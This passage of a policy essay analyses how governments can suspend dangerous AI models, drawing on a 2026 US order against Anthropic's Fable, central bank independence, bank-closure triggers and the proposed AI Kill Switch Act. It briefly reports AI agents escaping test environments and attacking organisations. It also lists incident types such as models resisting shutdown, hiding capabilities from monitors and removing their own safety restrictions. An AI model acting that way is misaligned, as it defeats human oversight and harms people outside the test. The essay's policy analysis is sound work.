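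Once the shutdown was public, officials created a way to end it. On 13 June Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return. The new classifier met that condition. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, implying that the facts had changed. In the survey experiments on broken threats, presidents lost little or no support if they cited new information that experts accepted, and here the government's own testers had approved the change.

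That does not show that the classifier was a pretext. It would have been useful both to an administration that was satisfied and to one that was only tired of the dispute. The classifier blocked one known technique, and Anthropic says people will find others. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the classifier affected the politics more than it reduced the danger.

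### Who put pressure on the government

Users did not mobilise as they had for TikTok or GPT-4o, at least not on a scale mentioned in the main news accounts. They had known Fable for three days and could still use Anthropic's other models. Anthropic apologised to its customers and called the order a misunderstanding, but its statement did not ask them to contact officials. The organised pressure came from cybersecurity professionals, who wanted the models for defensive work. Some members of Congress also objected. Within a week, the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office questioned the new use of export law.

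Pressure to restrain the model had come from companies too. Trump told Axios that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in. There is no good evidence that Amazon used a security warning to damage Anthropic, although a rival can do this. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion, and Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models. Amazon also stood to lose a lot of money if the shutdown ruined Anthropic.

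### Fast action and partisan action

The withdrawal in June 2026 offers some reassurance to officials who fear that democratic governments are too slow to restrain AI. It required no new statute, the president supported it, and a model went offline about a day after the warning. If Fable really had been about to help somebody attack the power grid, a month of consultation might have been disastrous.

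The government could move this fast because very little constrained it. It had not published a standard that Fable had failed, and no court or other department had to agree. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The Harvard Law Review observes that it also did not explain what military intelligence users could do with the models. An administration that wanted to punish a company for its politics could have followed the same steps.

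Suppose the department head from the earlier examples is deciding whether to suspend two models, each with a 15% risk of disaster. One belongs to a developer that her party dislikes, so suspending it would win her support, and *a* is −1. The other belongs to a generous donor, and *a* is 9. With *b* at 20, she suspends the disliked company's model and would do so even at zero risk. She leaves the donor's model online because her threshold for it is 45%. Society would want either model suspended at any risk above 5%, so her order against the disliked company is correct. An investigator who examined that order alone would find nothing wrong, and could detect the bias only by comparing her two decisions.

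The possibility of such orders can influence companies that never receive one. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model if they did not follow the voluntary process. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that no sane developer will now release a leading model without asking the government. He expects a pattern in which the government overreaches, partly reverses itself and keeps some of the control it gained. Developers who consult the government may release safer models. But if approval depends on personal relations as well as test results, they also have a reason to spend money on winning favour, avoid criticising the administration and hire experts with acceptable politics. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that companies might also become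 less open with the government about their models. Officials would then have worse information about the next danger.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but it asked for a statutory process with clear and fair rules. Such a process would make a partisan order easier to detect, though it would probably have taken longer than a day.

One case can't show how often governments act quickly or for partisan reasons. This one became famous because officials acted. If they had set a warning aside until after the midterms, the public might never have heard of it. Anthropic was also an unusual target because it favoured regulation, complied within five hours and sent its engineers to Washington. A developer with a year-old model, millions of customers who depended on it and a willingness to campaign against the officials responsible would have been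 a much harder test.

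## Giving the decision to an independent body

An official who depends on voters or a president may leave a dangerous model online until after an election, or suspend a model because her party dislikes the company that made it. A legislature could guard against both by giving the decision to someone with less to gain or lose. Such an arrangement, called insulation, weakens the link between an oversight decision and the political fortunes of whoever makes it. Central banks are the best-studied example.

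### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a well-informed government that wants only what is best for the public may abandon a good policy. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, the defences are worth their price, and the government pays. People expect this, so they build. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best in advance stops being best once people have acted on their expectations.

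Inflation works in a similar way. Workers and firms agree wages on the basis of the inflation they expect, and a government can then lower unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society's welfare is

4(*π* − *π*ᵉ) − *π*²/2,

where *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expected. Whatever they expected, the government does best by raising inflation to 4%. People work this out and expect 4%, so nobody is surprised, unemployment doesn't fall, and society loses 8. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would lose nothing. Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she gives the harm from inflation four times the usual weight, she stops at 1%, and society loses only 0.5. Rogoff also showed that she should not care about inflation alone, because she would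 then do too little to soften a recession.

A promise to suspend dangerous AI models has the same weakness. Suppose a government announces that it will suspend any model with a risk of disaster above 5%. If firms believe this, they keep backup software at a total cost of 1, and a suspension does 5 units of damage. If they don't, they let their backups lapse, and a suspension does 20. Officials later estimate that a model's risk is 15%, and a disaster would do 100 units of damage, as before. Without backups, a suspension would do 20 units of damage to avert an expected loss of 15, so even an official who cares only about the public would leave the model online. Firms keep no backups because they expect this decision.

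A regulator who gave disasters one and a half times their usual weight would count the expected loss of 15 as 22.5 and suspend the model even if firms had no backups. Firms that knew this would keep their backups, and society would lose 6 instead of 15. But if the firms failed to prepare, she would impose a loss of 20 to avert one of 15. Delegation can therefore help even when politicians are perfectly public-spirited, though some of the regulator's decisions will look wrong when she makes them.

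### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. The countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

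That comparison can't show that independence caused low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s might have insisted on stable prices even if their central bank had not been independent. Posen (1995) argued that financial firms opposed to inflation bring about both independent central banks and low inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997) found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. In developing countries, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence did not predict inflation, though how often governments replaced their central bank governors did.

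Changes within a country are better evidence. In May 1997, days after winning an election, Britain's new government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, and bond prices soon implied that investors expected lower long-run inflation. Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) studied reforms in many countries and found the largest effect where limits on politicians' power were moderate. A new law changed little where politicians could ignore it, and there was less to correct where other institutions already restrained them. Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and still found an effect after correcting for journals' preference for striking results.

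Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than early comparisons suggested and only where politicians respect it. The Federal Reserve was legally independent, for example, but Richard Nixon still pressed its chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The British government sets its central bank a target of 2% inflation, and statisticians publish the actual rate every month. No legislature could give an AI regulator a similar target, because nobody can reliably turn a model's test scores into a probability of disaster. If the legislature told the regulator to keep the risk "acceptable", the regulator would have to decide what was acceptable, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether it had succeeded.

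Drastic decisions about AI are also rare. A central bank sets interest rates about eight times a year, so legislators can spot a run of bad judgements within a few years. Suppose a careless AI agency leaves three models online during its head's term, each with a 15% risk of disaster. There is a 61% chance that nothing goes wrong. If a careful agency leaves three models online with a 1% risk each, that chance is 97%. Legislators who see no disasters will therefore learn little about whether their agency is careful.

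An AI agency can be legally independent of a company and still rely on it for nearly all its information, because the people who best understand a leading model usually work for its developer. Central banks, by contrast, employ hundreds of economists and can collect most of the data they need. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, at roughly 30. Its total funding since 2024 is about $30 million, and he estimates that its British counterpart spends about ten times as much.

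An interest rate also applies to everybody, whereas a suspension targets one company, which has a strong reason to fight it. The evidence from central banks therefore supports only the claim that legal protection can change what officials do when politicians respect that protection. It doesn't show that a protected AI regulator would make good decisions.

### What makes a body independent

| Feature | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
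|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new government replacing all the members at once | Members may seek reappointment, or a job with a developer |
| Protection from dismissal | A threat to fire a member over a particular decision | Politicians can still apply pressure in private |
| Its own funding | Budget cuts after an unpopular decision | Fees from developers would make the agency depend on them |
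| Published reasons | Favours and grudges that nobody has to explain | The most important evidence may be too sensitive to publish |

Protection from dismissal supports the other features. Without it, a seven-year term limits how long an official can serve, but a president can still remove her at any time.

Insulation also doesn't improve an official's judgement by itself. Like a last term in office, it helps only if the official cares about the public, so who is appointed still matters a great deal.

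### Trump v. Slaughter

Since 29 June 2026, the US Congress has been unable to protect most regulators from dismissal by the president. The Supreme Court case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and Congress had allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Court held by six votes to three that the restriction was unconstitutional, overruling the 1935 precedent that had supported it.

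The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. An AI agency that could order a developer to take a model offline would almost certainly exercise it too.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the three dissenting justices objected that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887, and left lower courts to guess which officials it covered.

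Central banking is the one clear exception so far. On the same day, in a case about the attempted dismissal of the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, the Court voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection from dismissal without cause. As Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept out of political control. An AI agency has no predecessor from the 1790s, so Americans who want to copy the central bank model for AI would have to do without this protection, one of the model's main features.

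Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before an agency acts. If members came from both parties, a president's appointees could not then punish a disliked company on their own. But the same rule would also block some necessary orders. Suppose each of five members has a 70% chance of recognising that a model is dangerous and voting to suspend it, independently of the others. The order would pass 84% of the time if it needed three votes, but only 53% if it needed four. Congress could reduce this problem by letting a bare majority impose a short suspension and requiring four votes to extend it. None of this would stop a president from dismissing members whose votes he disliked, and if he left their seats empty, the agency might have too few members to act.

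Another possibility is to separate investigating a danger from acting on it. The Court noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may fall outside the executive, but didn't define their limits. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a panel that tests models and publishes its findings from removal, while leaving the power to suspend models with a removable official. The National Transportation Safety Board has a roughly similar role, investigating accidents and recommending changes that it can't impose. A published warning could make the department head in the opening example more willing to act. Suppose it lowered the political damage she would suffer for acting from 6 to 4, because she could point to the panel, and raised the blame for inaction from 20 to 32, because everyone would know she had been warned. Her threshold would then fall from 30% to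 12.5%, and she would act on her staff's estimate of 15%. The courts might not accept the panel's protection, particularly if it could compel developers to hand over their models.

### A proposal for an American review agency

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wrote his proposal in response to the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. He argues that Congress should create a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings, because neither would be much use without the other. The evaluator would be an agency developed from CAISI. It would review leading models for 30 days before release, and outside evaluators would confirm its results.

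For an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the evidence and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to give written reasons within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Rasser argues that three days would be enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review.

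The remedies would depend on the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency might require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people who wanted to misuse it, the agency might require the developer to restrict access and keep better logs. It would impose temporary restrictions if users could get past the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Milder options make it easier to act, since an official might lose six times as much by suspending a model as by restricting a single function. But they also give the developer more to bargain for, since a company will usually argue that a patch is enough if a patch is one of the options.

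To prevent capture, Rasser proposes staggered terms for the agency's leaders, unclassified findings, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the agency's work, and the agency would close unless Congress renewed it. Public funding removes one source of dependence on developers, but developers can lobby the legislators who control that funding or fund campaigns against them. Developers would also know when the renewal vote was coming and could prepare for it. Rasser's article, published less than a month after the Slaughter ruling, relies on fixed terms but doesn't discuss the president's power to cut them short.

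Rasser contends that any risk of capture in a statutory agency is "strictly less" than in a system where outcomes depend on which chief executive can reach which cabinet member. That is too strong, since a permanent agency gives those seeking influence a lasting target. But informal government is certainly open to influence too. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the signing of an earlier AI order in May about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. The order would only have set up a voluntary review, and its draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. No agency had to hear the other side or explain the change of mind.

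### The European Commission

The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and no voter elects its members directly. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them for five years. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. However, the AI Office is part of the Commission and lacks the separate legal protection that the European Central Bank has. Christoph points out that the Commission imposes the fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement that comes from leaving data protection to 27 national systems. It can also fine a developer just for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

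So far the European Commission has used these powers cautiously. It describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers in reserve. These talks may fix problems faster than a legal case would. They may also hide leniency, because outsiders can't tell whether officials have resolved a problem or decided not to pursue it.

Its first serious test concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that the Commission asked both companies for information in October, and that Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin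 that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the investigations are late, doubt about the law would explain the delay at least as well as political pressure.

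The Commission is nevertheless open to pressure through trade. In 2025 its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, planned to fine Google on 1 September for abusing its position in online advertising. The Commission halted the announcement hours beforehand, after opposition from the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and lobbying from Washington (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025, *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*). *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the European Union was waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. Šefčovič defended his intervention as "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says 'procedures exist for a reason' after blocking EU's Google fine*). The Commission announced a €2.95 billion fine on 5 September (Macfarlanes, *Google adtech case highlights growing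 politicisation of competition enforcement*).

So the pressure gave Google four more days. That delay matters little in a dispute about past advertising practices, but could matter a great deal if a model were helping someone attack a power grid.

Washington has since become more aggressive. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €890 million, and the next day Trump announced an investigation of European trade practices and predicted a "substantial" tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). That dispute was about competition law, but American critics already make similar complaints about the AI Act. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act's compliance costs and fines fall mainly on American companies and could weaken them against China.

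A tariff would be a real loss to Europeans, so the Commission can't ignore the threat. Suppose the threat adds 4 to society's loss from suspending an American model, raising society's threshold from 5% to 9%. A 15% risk would still justify a suspension. But for a commissioner whose home country exports cars, the political damage from acting might double from 6 to 12, raising her threshold from 30% to 60%. Member states can't give her orders, but she may need her own government to nominate her for a second term.

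### Who should decide how much risk to accept?

The most serious objection to an independent AI agency is that it would be undemocratic. Technical experts have no special authority over whether to accept a 5% risk of disaster in return for better medicine and cheaper services, because that is a question about values. A lasting halt to AI development could affect a country's wealth, its security and the lives of people not yet born. If unelected officials made that choice and the public disagreed, voters could not vote them out. The Supreme Court's majority made a version of this argument in Slaughter, quoting an earlier decision: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." The majority added that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress, so they may not escape politics.

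Economists have a partial answer from central banking. Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguished the freedom to choose a goal from the freedom to choose how to reach it. Elected politicians can set the inflation target and leave only the interest rate to the bank. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate only where they can state a clear objective, the public's preferences are fairly settled, and the agency won't have to make large choices about values or who gains and loses.

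By Tucker's tests, Congress could reasonably let an agency suspend a model for 30 days if outsiders can make it write working attacks on power grids, since hardly anyone wants such a tool on sale and the suspension is short. A permanent ban on training more capable models would fail the tests, because people disagree deeply about it and it would redistribute much money and power. But an agency could turn the first kind of decision into the second without a vote by renewing a 30-day suspension every month for two years.

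Legislators can reserve the power to overrule the agency. In Canada, the finance minister can direct the central bank to change its policy, but must do so in writing and publish the direction. No minister has used this power. An AI law could likewise let a minister restore a suspended model but require her to sign her name to the decision. She would take the blame for any disaster that followed, which should make her hesitate to do a developer a favour. In the United States, Congress could overrule an agency by passing a statute, but the president could veto it, and the Supreme Court decided in 1983 that Congress can't cancel executive decisions by its own vote alone.

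If a minister can override the independent body, the developer has someone else to pressure. During a campaign, the developer might persuade the minister that restoring the model would win votes. But voters could at least see who made the decision, which is harder when officials quietly decline to act.

### Capture and excessive caution

An agency that deals with five or six developers every week may come to share their views. Its staff need the developers' cooperation, and many of them could earn far more by working for one. The public, which benefits from strict testing, is not represented in these dealings. Making the agency independent of politicians does not prevent this, and may make it worse if elected critics of the industry can no longer intervene.

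Banning officials from working for a developer for two years after they leave the agency would weaken one reason for them to be lenient. It would also discourage good engineers from joining, especially if their skills would be out of date by the time the ban ended. The government could pay them during those two years, and the cost would be modest compared with the damage from one bad decision. Restrictions on hiring from industry need more care, because an agency that refused to hire anyone from a leading developer would struggle to understand leading models.

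A public log of contacts would show who had met the agency's staff, when, and about which model. If officials dropped a planned suspension two days after a call from the developer's chief executive, journalists could ask whether the call had influenced the decision. The log would also have to cover the White House or the minister's office. Sacks called the president directly, so an agency's log would not have recorded the call. Even a complete log would not show officials' unspoken hopes of a future job.

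Insulated officials may also be too cautious. Drug regulators have long faced this criticism. Patients harmed by a bad drug can identify the official who approved it, whereas patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it existed. An agency that reviews AI models before release would be in the same position. People don't miss tools they have never used, so delay would do the agency almost no political damage, and it would block models whose risk was too small to justify doing so. If the same agency also had to decide on models already in wide use, it would face much louder complaints from users and might be too lenient.

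Judicial review guards against orders driven by excessive caution or grudges. A court can ask whether the agency had evidence, followed its procedure and considered a milder remedy. It is much less able to judge whether a risk is 3% or 15%, and it may be slow. The government withdrew the June order against Anthropic only a week after a customer sued over it. The law could require courts to hear such cases within days, but a judge who paused the order during the hearing would put the model back online before anyone had determined whether it was safe.

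### The case against a single regulator

Public choice economists assume that officials pursue their own interests, as people in business do. On this view, a central AI regulator will tend to seek a larger budget and wider powers, avoid embarrassment, and write rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't. Making such an agency independent would make it harder to correct. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch expresses a similar doubt, calling the old hope of neutral technical experts at the FTC "a bit 'quaint'".

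Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator is a poor choice for practical and political reasons, and that ordinary regulation is unlikely to adapt fast enough. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on price, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, so one body's mistake need not become a rule for the whole industry.

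Competition could also reward the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, including government oversight of the private certifiers. But an official would still have to withdraw a lax certifier's authorisation, perhaps when millions of people are using the models it approved, and would face the same pressures as the department head.

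Private certification also doesn't solve the problem of emergencies, because a certifier can't make a company switch off a model, and a company that joined voluntarily can presumably leave. A government could combine the two approaches by having competing private evaluators test models and publish their disagreements, while a public body keeps the power to suspend models. Rasser's agency would do some of this by accrediting several evaluators. If the agency assigned them to models at random and paid them from public funds, a developer could not choose the most lenient one.

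## Fixing the decision in advance

An independent agency still has to decide, after a warning, whether to suspend a model that millions of people use. A legislature can make part of that decision in advance by writing a trigger into law, meaning a condition that requires or starts an action once it is met. A minister can drop a red line she has only announced if she is willing to face the voters, but if the line is in a statute, she has to break the law or persuade the legislature to change it. The United States has tried triggers for failing banks, stock market crashes and surplus military bases.

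### Failing banks

During the 1980s, American regulators often let failing banks and savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. The Government Accountability Office's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) put the crisis's cost to the deposit insurance funds at more than $125 billion. In 1991 Congress responded by tying regulators' actions to a bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must submit a plan to rebuild that capital. Restrictions tighten below 6%. Once a stricter measure of capital falls to 2% of total assets, the regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days.

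The rule had its first real test in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks fell below the first threshold between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and only 30 were back in good health by the end of the period. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without going through the process, with a median loss of 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rule had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

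Regulators often acted late. By the time they first used the rule on the 270 banks, 40% of the banks had already fallen past the first threshold to a lower one. Regulators had usually known of the trouble in advance, since the typical failed bank on a watch list had been there for 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no other enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% had faced none until the last 90.

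Regulators were much more reliable where the law left them no choice. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the Offices of Inspector General of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Treasury and the Federal Reserve found that regulators had promptly closed the 117 banks that reached the lowest category, as the law required. The 1991 law also contained a section on bad management and risky lending, which could have caught problems before a bank lost its capital. In 1994 Congress gave regulators considerable flexibility over when to use that section. From 2006 to early 2010, one regulator used it on 21 institutions, and the FDIC, which runs the insurance fund, used it twice. This is close to a direct comparison of "shall" and "may", because the same agencies applied both sections in the same years. The comparison is imperfect because regulators said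 they had other tools that worked as well and faster.

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated that delays in closing 433 banks that failed between 2007 and 2014 accounted for up to $18.5 billion of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC expected to lose on them. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Close failing banks before they cost US billions of dollars, says study* (2017), the banks had crossed the researchers' proposed threshold an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. Some waiting may be sensible, however. *Optimal forbearance of bank resolution* models a regulator who watches depositors withdraw their money and chooses when to step in. In that model, fast intervention can't both minimise public losses and be the best policy overall.

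The rule's main fault was that its condition depended on capital, which falls only after loans have gone bad and the bank has admitted it. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed and 1% at healthy ones, but most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Silicon Valley Bank still met its capital requirements shortly before its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) notes that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the time, three times the average for similar banks. Its failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

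The rule did help state regulators like those who had delayed bank closures before elections for governor. Federal regulators told GAO that it empowered state officials to close the weakest banks, "often in the face of significant pressure to forbear". Banks also kept more capital than the rule required, to stay well above its thresholds.

### Stock exchanges and military bases

On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Exchanges then adopted automatic halts. Under the present rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Nobody had to judge whether those falls were serious, because everyone could see the index. A mistaken 15-minute halt also does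 little damage.

In the 1980s many members of Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but each defended the base in their own state or district, and for about a decade the Pentagon closed no major base. Under a 1990 law, the defense secretary proposed a list of closures, and an independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days.

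A member of Congress could therefore vote against the list, tell voters at home that she had fought for their base, and still expect the base to close. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 to let the list stand. Congress never rejected a list, and five rounds of closures, the first under a similar earlier law, shut more than 350 sites.

| | Failing banks | Stock exchanges | Military bases |
|---|---|---|---|
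| Condition | A capital ratio from the bank's own accounts | A fall in a public index | No single number; a commission's judgement under published criteria |
| Result if nobody intervenes | The regulator must close the weakest banks | Trading stops | The closures go ahead |
| Who shares the blame | Congress, which wrote the rule | The exchanges and their regulator, which agreed the rule beforehand | The defense secretary, the commission, the president and Congress |

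A good triggering condition matters less when there is a strong default to act and the blame is widely shared. That helps with AI, because test scores are a much worse measure of danger than a share index is of a crash. A legislature could follow the example of the base closures by having a panel test every leading model twice a year and submit a list of those that need restricting. The restrictions would take effect after ten days unless the cabinet rejected the whole list. The department head could not spare a donor's model while suspending one from a company they disliked. But the arrangement would help little in an emergency, when the list may contain only one model.

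### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The act gives the decision to restrain a system to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. All four officials are political appointees.

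The first part of the bill would require a covered developer to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. On a literal reading, a new model, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, might not be covered because it earned nothing the year before. The secretary could probably close this gap, since the bill requires the department to update the definitions every year.

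The emergency power depends on a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

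The secretary has to determine that one of these "has occurred". The department head in the opening example could not, because nobody has yet used her model to attack a power grid. A secretary might stretch the fourth category to cover a model that helps a malicious user, but only after somebody has misused it.

An incident also doesn't count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense, because without it the developers who looked hardest for dangerous behaviour would face the most orders and might stop looking. But most early evidence of danger comes from tests. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable by probing it, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors nevertheless present the bill as an answer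 to that episode.

Their other example is no easier to fit under the bill. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), an article supporting the bill, describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's servers. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The government could reply that the test ended when the model escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". A court might accept that, but officials would have to win the argument while the model was still loose.

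If the secretary finds a covered incident, the bill says the secretary "may" order the developer to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, but it doesn't require an order. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and doesn't say whether the court may pause the order.

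A developer that defied an emergency order would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine for a while might cost it less than obeying. The attorney general could also ask a court to compel the developer to obey.

Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for an emergency law. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and that California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill would require the secretary to report to Congress after issuing an order, but not after learning of an incident and taking no action.

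The bill would therefore supply a clear legal power and a working switch, both of which American officials lacked in June 2026. Acting would be somewhat less risky for them because they would be less likely to lose in court. But the decision would still rest with an appointee whom the president can dismiss, and that appointee could act only after something had gone wrong. The bill also doesn't restrict training. Lieu told CNBC that "we don't slow down how they build their models", and *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that the bill as written would not affect models whose weights anyone can download.

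At the end of November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended in early January. If Congress does not pass it by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What mandatory wording would change

If Congress replaced "may" with "shall", a secretary who wanted to avoid acting could still decline to find that an incident had occurred, and the duty to act would never arise. To remove that choice, Congress would also have to change the condition that triggers the duty.

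| The bill | A mandatory version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary "may" order action | The secretary "shall" order action within 72 hours | Waiting would break the law |
| The secretary determines whether an incident has occurred | A testing panel certifies that a model has crossed a published line | The secretary could not avoid the duty by making no finding |
| An incident must have happened outside testing | A failed test is enough | Officials could act before any damage |
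| The secretary reports to Congress on orders | The secretary also publishes reasons for not acting | Voters could see when an official had held back |

In the threshold model, a legal duty to act would reduce the political damage an official suffers for acting. It would also increase the blame for inaction, because an official who waited would have broken the law. If the damage from acting fell from 6 to 3 and the blame for inaction rose from 20 to 30, she would act on risks above 10% instead of 30%.

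Even mandatory wording needs somebody to enforce it. The TikTok law was mandatory, but the executive branch didn't apply it for a year. Congress could give particular people, such as the operators of power grids, the right to sue an official who ignored a trigger. A court might still take weeks to rule, and the Justice Department would probably argue that an unelected panel can't dictate to the president's appointee.

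### When most alarms are false

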